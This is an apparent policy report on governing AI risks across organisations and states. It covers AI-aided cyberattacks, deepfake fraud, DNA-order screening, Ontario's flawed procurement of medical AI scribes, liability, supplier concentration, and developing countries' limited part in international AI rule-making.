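Mythos Preview showed a clear improvement in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Some people had seen little difference between Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests that were too easy to separate them and partly to results from an earlier version of Mythos. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

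The practical gain in finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same spending. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms overall and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

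It is mildly encouraging that defenders without access can find many of their own flaws with models anyone can buy, if they have people to check and fix those flaws. The jump in models' ability to exploit flaws is less encouraging, because attackers will benefit from it once comparable models spread.

Some security practitioners thought the alarm was excessive. In May, Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that the official response went beyond what anyone knew about how the model's abilities would work in practice (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). The open-weight model that could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks by October has weakened the argument for calm, although a demonstration by researchers does not amount to widespread criminal use.

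### Rich targets and weak ones

Attackers who want money weigh what an attempt is likely to bring in against what it costs, so they may pass over the worst-defended victim. Suppose a large bank has $1 million within an attacker's reach and repels nine attacks in ten, while a credit union has $20,000 within reach and repels four in ten. An attempt on the bank brings in $100,000 on average, and an attempt on the credit union brings in $12,000. If skilled labour makes each attempt cost $50,000, only the bank is worth attacking.

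If AI reduces the cost of an attack to $10,000, both targets are profitable. The bank is still much more profitable, but software can attack many targets at once, so the attacker no longer has to choose. Small institutions may therefore lose the protection of not being worth attacking. This seems a better reason to worry about them than the idea that criminals will abandon rich targets for poor ones.

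Attackers can also use poorly protected organisations to reach richer ones. According to the OECD, they are shifting towards indirect access through smaller suppliers and service providers, and small and medium-sized firms are the least secure part of the supply chain. The small firm is a victim too, but its customer may suffer the larger loss.

A state that wants to disrupt an opponent may attack a hospital or a power company even if it has little money to steal. Leicht lists terrorism and blackmail among the threats to rich middle powers but gives no data on losses.

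### Fraud with synthetic voices and video

Weakly governed places serve mainly as bases for cross-border fraud. Scam compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, many of which hold trafficked workers, defraud people in much richer countries. The US Treasury estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations in Southeast Asia. That figure covers all kinds of scams and doesn't show how much AI contributed. It also excludes victims in poorer countries, who may lose smaller sums that matter more to them and may be less likely to report their losses.

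Synthetic voices and video help such groups impersonate people their victims trust. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Both Britain and Hong Kong have ample police and regulators. This part of the problem isn't a coordination failure, because a second check on large transfers would have protected Arup whatever other companies did.

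Closing the bases that fraud groups work from is harder. A state that raids a compound pays for the police, while most of the people it protects live abroad. If local officials also profit from the compound, their interests conflict with those of the victims' governments. Foreign governments can offer money and investigators or threaten sanctions, but pressure on one country may just move the fraud to another. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2025 that Southeast Asian groups were expanding into Africa, South America and the Pacific islands. A fraud group needs only one permissive place to work from, so policing across possible host countries is a weakest-link problem.

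### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA by post. Many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities, because someone could otherwise buy parts of a pathogen. AI makes this more worrying because it may give more people the knowledge to use what they buy.

Mail-order DNA is the closest of the three risks to a pure weakest-link problem. If nine suppliers refuse an order and the tenth fills it, the refusals achieve little beyond delay. The supplier's country could serve as a base for an attack, and a contagious disease could cause harm anywhere. No attack using mail-order DNA is publicly known, so nobody can say from experience where the losses would fall.

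Rules for screening synthetic DNA orders differ between countries. In 2024, the United States issued a framework that relied on conditions on federal research funding, while Britain published voluntary guidance. A careful supplier therefore pays for checks that a competitor may skip, and it can lose customers who want their orders quickly. An importing country could reduce that disadvantage by requiring foreign suppliers to screen too, but its rule would not cover sales to other countries.

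However, the evidence doesn't support blaming only poorly governed countries. In a controlled test that MIT researchers made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. When nearly every supplier's screening is weak, raising the worst supplier to the level of the rest would achieve little. Better screening software would help more. It is a best-shot good because one team can develop an improvement that all suppliers use. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could escape screening software, and that the team had worked with the software's makers on improvements before publishing. These improvements work only for suppliers that install them, so a common minimum standard would still be necessary.

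### Warning everyone at once

Shared warnings are the cheapest of the proposed remedies. Free-riding discourages finding and disclosing flaws, just as it discourages incident reporting, and Aldasoro and colleagues recommend coordinated scanning and information-sharing to correct it. Smaller banks already depend on intelligence that larger ones share, according to Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*.

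Only one organisation needs to discover a software flaw (a best-shot good), but everyone has to act on the warning (a weakest-link good). Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so publication protects organisations that install the fix within hours but may endanger those that take weeks. A warning system for poorer members therefore needs to include help with installation. It could also give hospitals and payment system operators confidential notice before publication, as software companies sometimes do for important customers. But notifying more recipients makes a leak more likely, and governments may hesitate to share with rivals what they know about attackers.

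### Response teams across borders

Besides cross-border response teams, Chatham House proposes emergency channels between governments and companies, with Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as possible hosts. A shared team makes good use of scarce specialists when emergencies in different states are unrelated. If each of ten states needs help in one week out of twenty, at random, then no more than one needs it in 91 percent of weeks, so a single team would usually be enough.

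If ten states shared a response team, they would all need it at the same time during an attack like WannaCry. The host state would be tempted to keep the team at home, and the others might find that they had paid for help they couldn't get. Members would have to agree beforehand which systems to protect first, perhaps starting with those through which an attack would spread furthest. They would also need advance permission for foreign specialists to enter a bank's or hospital's systems, because this is difficult to negotiate during an attack. For the worst events, each state needs some staff of its own, and the shared team may help mainly by telling them quickly what has worked elsewhere.

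### Paying for other people's defences

Subsidies come closest to addressing the weakest link directly. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one member's costs can benefit everyone. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to the use of frontier models, so that financial institutions can respond together. Sharing specialists and licences would spread the fixed costs that burden small banks most.

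A subsidy can also discourage the recipient from paying for improvements itself. If the improvement in the example cost $10 million instead of $30 million, the weak member would gain $6.2 million by buying it alone, but it would wait if it expected the strong members to pay. Donors should therefore concentrate on members that couldn't justify the expense themselves. They should fund staff and the replacement of old systems as well as access to a model.

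A minimum standard can make members of a network less likely to wait for one another to improve security. Varian shows that making members pay for every breach they cause does not generally produce the right level of care in a weakest-link system. Making them pay only if they fell below a set standard can, because each member then has a reason to meet the standard if the others do. Few international networks have a court to enforce such a rule, but a payment network can require members to meet the standard as a condition of connection. Without a subsidy, this might cut off banks in the poorest countries that can't afford a security team, and their customers would lose access to payments.

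## Firms and public bodies that buy AI from others

When hospitals, schools, local authorities and small software companies buy or build on another company's AI model, they rely on software they cannot inspect. A bank can be in the same position even if it meets every security standard its payment network sets. Unlike states, these organisations answer to a government that can impose a common rule on all of them, so their coordination failures should be easier to fix.

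### The position of a single buyer

Buyers often do not fully understand the AI they buy. In a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, nearly half of those using AI only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

Trying a product before buying it is less useful for AI than for ordinary software. Healthcare Dive reports that a medical note-taking system can write a different note each time it processes the same consultation, and that its accuracy can decline over time. The supplier may also change the underlying model, so a school that tried a tutoring program in April may be using a different model by September. The supplier may have had no choice, because it rents the model from a developer that retires old versions. A single school can complain or cancel, but it is too small a customer to get the contract rewritten.

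Buyers also have a reason to hide their failures, as with the near misses that hospitals fix without reporting.

Managers may not know which AI systems their staff use. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers the Canadian province's civil service between April and August 2025. Unapproved sites accounted for 94 percent of staff use of popular generative AI websites, and the one approved site for the other 6 percent. Only 3 percent of staff had taken the government's course on responsible use. Ontario could block the unsafe sites and make the course compulsory regardless of what others did, so this is not a coordination failure.

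### Buying a note-taking system

The same audit examined Ontario's purchase of "AI scribes", programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the patient's record. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran a competition and approved 20 vendors. Since April 2025, doctors have been able to buy from this list, but they may also buy elsewhere.

Central testing makes sense because thousands of clinics would otherwise have to run the same tests or go without them. Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes their systems produced. All 20 systems it later approved had made mistakes.

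| Mistake | Approved systems that made it (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented findings or suggestions for treatment | 9 |

Some notes stated that there were "no masses found", though nobody in the recordings had discussed masses.

These systems passed because accuracy was worth only 4 percent of the score, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30 percent. No criterion had a minimum mark, so a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still collected 437 of the 530 points, above the pass mark of 371. Eleven of the approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and Supply Ontario accepted their own declarations instead. Vendors also produced the test notes out of the evaluators'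 sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in appointments (Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is only slightly reassuring, because the vendors whose software made the errors then won approval. He also told reporters that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). But the software did not have to make doctors confirm they had checked a note, and two Ontario doctors write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians had been assured that approved systems met provincial requirements.

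The findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, so the products may be better now. Supply Ontario has agreed, at least in part, to all the recommendations addressed to it, including minimum marks for accuracy and live demonstrations.

### Who answers for a wrong note

Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case over an AI scribe, though such cases can take years to surface. Suppose the scribe records the wrong drug, a tired doctor signs the note, and a colleague later relies on the note and harms the patient. The model's developer, the scribe vendor, the purchasing agency, the clinic and the doctor who signed would all have contributed to the harm.

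In the United States, the doctor is the most exposed to liability. Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign each entry in the medical record, whether or not AI drafted it. To win a malpractice suit, the patient would have to show that the error was serious, that the doctor missed it, that the record fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*).

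Suing the companies behind the software is harder. Stanford HAI says a bad but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better, understandable one, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. Having a person check the output can also shift liability towards the hospital. A hospital that adapts the software may take on still more liability, since some emerging legal frameworks treat a buyer that substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

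Patients filed a class action in California in April 2026 accusing two healthcare organisations, Sutter and Memorial, of using a tool bought from the company Abridge to record consultations without consent (Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*).

There is a good argument for holding the doctor responsible, because the doctor was in the room and can tell that the note names the wrong drug. But a Texas malpractice insurer warns that doctors may check less carefully as they come to rely on the software. And if doctors and hospitals pay for the errors, the companies that could prevent those errors at the source have less reason to do so.

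### How a rule for one firm can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a developer of general-purpose AI and a firm that adapts its model divide the work of making a product safe. The paper has since been published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

In the simplest version, the developer moves first and raises the product's safety from zero to *x*, at a cost of *x*². The adapter then raises it from *x* to *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *y*. Suppose the two firms split it equally.

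Without regulation, each firm adds safety until any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, which happens when each has added 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps about 0.188.

Suppose a regulator requires the adapter, but not the developer, to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The developer can now invest nothing in safety and rely on the adapter to reach 0.49 alone, since the adapter would still make a tiny profit. The developer saves 0.0625 and loses only 0.005 in revenue, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.49.

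| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 from the adapter | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 from the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 from the adapter | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1 from the adapter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

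A minimum of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter, much more than a minimum of 0.49 does. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing for safety. Above 0.5 the rule raises safety, but the adapter does nearly all the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will reduce safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

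Binding safety minimums for both firms work much better in this example, doubling safety and raising both firms' profits. The firms can't achieve this by themselves because of free-riding. If the developer voluntarily raised safety to 0.5, the adapter would add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125.

The result depends on assumptions that often fail in practice. In the model, customers can see how safe a product is and pay accordingly, firms always obey the rule, and safety is a single quantity that either firm can supply. But a company that makes medical software can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from the AI model it rents, and the developer can't check whether a clinic's staff review their notes. If the adapter can't do the developer's share of the safety work, a rule for the adapter gives the developer less reason to stop doing that work.

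The proof also covers one developer and one adapter. In a numerical example with three adapters, a rule for adapters alone reduced safety in two of the three products. Real developers sell to thousands of adapters around the world, so a weak Kenyan rule for Kenyan apps would hardly affect how much an American company spends on safety. The danger is greater if a very large market regulates only adapters. The EU imposes duties on both developers and adapters, although it has postponed many of those on high-risk uses.

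Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The model is a good reason to be wary of weak rules that leave out the developer, but it doesn't justify a state dropping duties that only a deployer can carry out, such as letting rejected loan applicants appeal.

### Many buyers and a few suppliers

Buyers that each choose sensibly can all end up depending on the same few companies. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80 percent.

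The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the three most common suppliers made up 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms named and 44 percent of the model providers. Outside suppliers accounted for a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022.

The Cambridge percentages add up to well over 100, which means many firms use models from more than one developer. This gives them some protection, but only if they can move a task from one model to another. A bank that uses one company's model to write customer letters and another's to detect fraud depends on both companies.

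Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts an October 2025 outage in which a fault in cloud infrastructure hit numerous financial firms at once. Although the fault wasn't in an AI model, such a fault also stops any model that runs on the failed servers. A fault that is harder to notice than an outage could be worse. If every bank used a model that underrated the same group of borrowers, an applicant whom one bank wrongly refused would get the same answer from the next.

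Buyers may underinvest in alternatives to a shared supplier because some of the benefit goes to other firms. Suppose ten banks use the same supplier, and a working backup costs each bank $4 million a year. A backup cuts the buyer's expected losses by $3 million a year and those of each other bank by $0.5 million, because payments keep flowing. No bank will buy one on its own, since it would lose $1 million. If all ten bought one, each would spend $4 million and avoid $7.5 million in expected losses.

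A banking supervisor can require banks to have a backup for the AI they buy, whereas several states would need a treaty to arrange the same thing. The supervisor first has to know which banks depend on which suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025) found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these dependencies, with gaps in their data and no common set of categories.

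### Buying together

Canada Health Infoway, a national body for digital health, has since tried group purchasing on a larger scale than Ontario. It offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence for an AI scribe from a list of approved vendors. A national advisory group set the medical, privacy and security requirements and took part in testing and live demonstrations, so the provinces didn't each have to repeat the work. More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks, and the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that they have used the tools in over 11.5 million consultations.

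In an independent evaluation, about 90 percent of clinicians called the tool valuable and roughly three-quarters reported saving time. About a fifth of those who saved time used that time to see or take on more patients. This is good evidence that group purchasing can spread a product quickly and that clinicians like the product. The figures come from clinicians' own impressions, so they don't measure whether the notes are accurate.

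When a purchasing agency tests AI scribes on behalf of many clinics, a bad evaluation misleads every clinic that trusts its list, rather than endangering only the patients of one clinic that did its own testing.

Group purchasing can also make more buyers depend on the same vendor. Nova Scotia chose one vendor for the whole province, while most other regions let clinicians pick any approved vendor. One large contract probably gives the province more bargaining power, but a fault in that vendor's product could affect every clinic in the programme. Approving several vendors reduces this risk, provided they don't all use the same underlying model.

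A group can also insist on better terms. A good contract would require notice before the supplier changes the model, a chance to test the new version, and a warning when another customer finds a fault. A supplier can ignore one clinic that asks for these terms more easily than it can ignore a province. In its competition, Supply Ontario gave 10 percent of the marks to contract negotiation, which included the changes vendors requested. The approved vendors averaged 47 points out of 53 on this part, which may mean that most of them asked for few changes.

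Standard terms would spare smaller buyers the legal work. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's roundtables with firms in late 2025 led to a proposal for minimum standards for outside AI suppliers. However, a vendor of AI scribes can promise only what its own supplier allows. If the developer can retire a model at a month's notice, the vendor can't credibly promise a hospital a year's notice.

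### Sharing warnings

Many banks and hospitals already belong to information-sharing centres, which pass on warnings about cyberattacks, often without naming the victim. The same centres could collect reports of AI faults, since anonymity makes reporting less embarrassing, but it is unclear whether members would submit them. A hospital's lawyers will be more reluctant to let it report a wrong medical note than a cyberattack, even anonymously, because the note may be evidence of the hospital's own negligence.

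Clinics may find it easier to get warnings from suppliers, since each supplier already receives complaints from many clinics. A contract or a law can require a supplier to tell all its customers about reported problems. This works for outages and for errors that customers notice, but clinics still need to check a sample of their notes for errors that no doctor spotted, such as a wrong drug.

### Insurance conditions

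An insurer that covers many hospitals pays for all their mistakes, so it has a reason to learn which AI products cause them. It can charge more for risky products or refuse to cover a hospital whose doctors don't check their notes. But insurance also makes the hospital less careful because somebody else pays for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that have underpriced policies to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard of policyholders taking less care. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks this is most likely for rare catastrophes, and suggests requiring the leading AI developers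 to insure against them through a specialised insurer.

By that reasoning, insurance should do less about ordinary faults such as a wrong medical note. Insurers also have few claims on which to base prices. The consultancy EisnerAmper reports that healthcare organisations are increasingly unsure which AI risks they can still insure. For now, insurers can probably help most by asking for simple precautions, such as having doctors review each note while they still remember the visit.

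### Overseeing the suppliers directly

Britain has gone furthest towards treating dependence on suppliers as a problem for the whole financial system. On 13 July 2026 its financial regulators began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties". A failure at one of them could affect many firms or markets at once, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

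Regulators can require these suppliers to practise handling disruptions, assess themselves, submit to expert reviews and report incidents to the authorities and affected firms (Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*). A single bank would struggle to get any of this by contract. The banks keep all their duties, which makes it harder for them to leave safety to the supplier. Rules for both firms have a similar effect in the Cornell model. The EU has a similar regime for technology suppliers to its financial sector.

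The British list contains no company whose main business is AI models, although Google and Microsoft also supply them. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Adding a model developer would fill only part of the gap, because the regime is about keeping services running, and a model can be always available and still misjudge borrowers. The regime also covers only finance. Hospitals and schools that use the same clouds may benefit from more reliable services, but nobody has to send them the incident reports.

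### Whether competition is enough

One objection is that buyers don't need any of this because suppliers compete. Ontario's doctors can choose among 20 approved scribes and many others, and a vendor whose notes are full of errors should lose customers. Trout's analysis partly supports this view, since it finds that market forces already add to the pressure of liability for ordinary product accidents. Competition also probably lowers prices and improves products quickly, and a slow approval process could hinder this.

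Competition among vendors of AI scribes rewards the qualities that buyers can see. A doctor notices if a scribe is slow or awkward to use, but may never notice a detail missing from a note. Vendors' claims are weak evidence of quality. Healthy Debate cites an investigation that found one approved Ontario vendor using testimonials from doctors who didn't exist. In a study of 11 commercial scribes published in 2026, graders rated the AI notes lower than clinicians' notes on all ten measures of quality. Some doctors may reasonably accept a slightly worse note to save an hour a day, but to make that choice they need to know how much worse it is.

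Competition among products can also hide their dependence on the same supplier. Twenty scribe vendors that rent the same model would compete on price and design, but their products would share the model's faults. Competition also doesn't remove the free-riding problem in the ten-bank example, because no vendor gains much by protecting the patients of clinics that use a rival's product.

Independent tests would make competition work better. If a purchasing group published each AI scribe's error rate and repeated the test after every major update, vendors would lose business over errors that doctors can't see for themselves.

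## Who takes part in international rule-making

A government can set common terms for the AI that its own hospitals and banks buy, but it has to work with other governments to agree on treaties, definitions and test methods. Most states have had little part in that work so far.

### Seven initiatives and 118 absentees

The UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN in its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

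The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, a 2022 ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, the G7's Hiroshima process, and declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. A presentation by the UN AI Advisory Body lists the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, which are the members of the G7. No other country could have taken part in all seven initiatives because one was the G7's own, so that half of the statistic follows almost automatically from the choice of initiatives.

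The 118 is more informative, especially by region.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The experts gave a summit declaration the same weight as two years of treaty drafting. They left out regional schemes and the UN's own texts, and they did not credit a country just for belonging to the European Union or the African Union.

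The count also does not separate states that were excluded from states that could have joined but did not. The G7 is closed to other states, but the OECD principles and the Council of Europe treaty are open to them. Under the tests used for other safeguards, a government that never signed the OECD principles lacked capacity if it had nobody to read them, and showed reasoned neglect if it saw little to gain from another non-binding text. Either may have been the case.

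### What has changed since 2024

The UN has since created two bodies for all its members, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly agreed by consensus to set them up in August 2025 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The panel's 40 experts came from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

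Members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI come from countries such as Senegal, Uganda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their governments, so the panel widens the range of people who assess the evidence without bringing any more governments into negotiations.

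Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Only 75 countries had taken part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, so more than 80 of the delegations must have come from the 118 countries that had taken part in none. Participation in the AI summits has broadened too. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the declaration from that year's summit in New Delhi, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

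Although attendance in Geneva was high, the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs and has no negotiated text. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* calls this the most important fact about the Dialogue's leverage. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs saw views converging: AI's promise needs to be weighed against its risks, gaps in infrastructure and skills persist, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. These points do not require any government to change what it does. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

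*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a mismatch in which developing countries have the most say in forums with wide legitimacy but little binding force, and the least say where binding decisions are made.

### When there are too many forums

The number of forums makes the mismatch worse. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge collected 327 official documents on AI from just four bodies: the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The UN surveyed its own entities and found 50 documents on AI governance from the 44 that replied.

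Small states have few people to send to international meetings. Each UN agency also deals with a different ministry, so a country's education ministry may discuss AI at UNESCO while its telecommunications ministry does so at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and its labour ministry at the International Labour Organization. Even a government that sends someone to all three may end up taking three different positions on AI.

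Suppose twelve small states want the same changes to AI rules, and six forums are discussing those rules. Each state can afford to staff two forums, and it takes six of the twelve arguing in a forum to win the changes there. If the states spread out evenly, each forum has only four of them, and they win in none. No state can fix this alone, because moving its experts to another forum would raise the number there only to five. If the states agreed to concentrate on four forums, with six states in each, they would win in all four for the same money.

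This meets the strict definition of a coordination failure, and it is easy to fix. Once the twelve states have a timetable, success depends on every one of them attending, so each has reason to attend as long as the changes are worth the cost of travel. Real negotiations have no such sharp threshold, but a delegation acting alone rarely achieves much in them.

Suppose a powerful government opens a seventh forum and invites three of the twelve states, perhaps with an offer of chips or investment. If each of the three leaves a different forum to attend, three of the four forums are left with five states each, and the group loses in all three, even if the host didn't intend this.

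Powerful states can also choose where to negotiate. The United States helped draft the Council of Europe treaty and signed it in 2024, voted against the UN panel's members in 2026, and leads its own supply-chain groupings. China leads a new cooperation organisation. A change of president explains some of this, but a small state can't move the negotiations elsewhere when its government changes. India and Brazil come closest to having the same choice, since both work through the G20, the UN and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and pick partners by subject.

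The UN's agencies add to the problem. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that agencies fight over mandates as donor money shrinks. Some lobby governments for positions that would strengthen one agency at another's expense. Delegations with no technical staff of their own are probably the easiest to persuade.

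Having several forums has some advantages. The UN AI Advisory Body accepts that selective groups made sense early on, when governments were experimenting and differed in how comfortable they were with the technology. Also, if one process stalls, others continue. This helps states that can follow every process more than those that have to guess which ones will matter.

### The Council of Europe treaty

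The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its members drafted the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member states over about two years. The Council of Europe lists the non-members as Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay from Latin America, along with Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. No state from Africa, the Caribbean, the Pacific islands, or South or Southeast Asia took part.

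The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024. In February 2025 the Council held a workshop in Paris, partly to promote African accession, with speakers from Egypt, Madagascar, Morocco and Tanzania (Council of Europe, *African engagement in global AI governance*). On 30 April 2025, almost eight months after the treaty opened for signature, Ghana became the second African state, after Cameroon, to join the Council's AI committee as an observer (Council of Europe, *Ghana Becomes Second African State to Join CAI as an Observer*, 2025).

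Joining a treaty late still has some value. Ghana has already joined the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, and an observer can follow the committee's later work. But once a treaty is finished, a state can only accept or decline the text. Nobody can say whether African negotiators would have changed this treaty, though they might well have asked for help with the cost of compliance.

For now Ghana can't accede to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members, and other countries become eligible to join only after that (Council of Europe (2025)). In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, none of them African, and one ratification, by the EU. Six of the eleven non-members that negotiated the treaty had not signed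 it: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

The negotiators also left each party some choice over how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. The negotiating group was fairly like-minded and did not include China, India or any African state, yet it settled for flexibility on how to treat the companies that build and sell most AI.

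### Technical standards

Much of the detail of AI rules comes from standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineers' association IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). If a treaty calls for "transparency", for example, a standard specifies which documents a company has to produce. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, describes standards as turning principles into practices an auditor can check. In the EU, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, so the committee that writes the standard largely decides what the law requires.

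Cai and Guan write that developing countries have limited representation and technical capacity in these bodies. This is a general judgement rather than a count of delegates, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. Nearly every state belongs to the ITU, which suggests that membership is often a smaller obstacle than regular participation. A committee may discuss a draft for years, and a country that can't send the same engineer repeatedly will struggle to influence it.

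Kenya took part in the AI safety institutes' joint tests and wrote some of the tasks, but others made the choices that could shape a future standard, such as how to score the tests.

States can still influence how AI terms are defined. The UN AI Advisory Body noted that standards bodies had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency in AI, and proposed a shared register of terms. Checking a list of definitions is a good place for a small state to start because it takes far less staff time than following every committee.

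### Different interests within the Global South

Developing countries want different things from AI governance, though diplomats often speak of the "Global South" as if it had one set of goals. Cai and Guan sort these countries into four types, according to what each country can do and what its government is trying to achieve.

| Type | Examples | Main aim | Internet use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal | Better farming, health care, schools and public services | 32–72% |
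| Rule-balancing | Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines | Flexible regional rules that avoid a choice between great powers | 67–98% |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Technology of their own and influence over international rules | 65–100% |
| External-embedding | Most Pacific and Caribbean states, Costa Rica, Uruguay | Ready-made rules and support from abroad | 30–92% |

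These differences lead to disagreements. India has about 296 data centres and Rwanda has 3. A rule that favours countries with their own computing power could help India while giving Rwanda another supplier to depend on. Cai and Guan expect the more capable states to prioritise industrial competitiveness and influence on standards, and the less capable ones to prioritise infrastructure and finance. They conclude that a united southern bloc is unlikely soon, and that looser cooperation is more plausible on particular subjects, such as affordable computing, open models and data in local languages.

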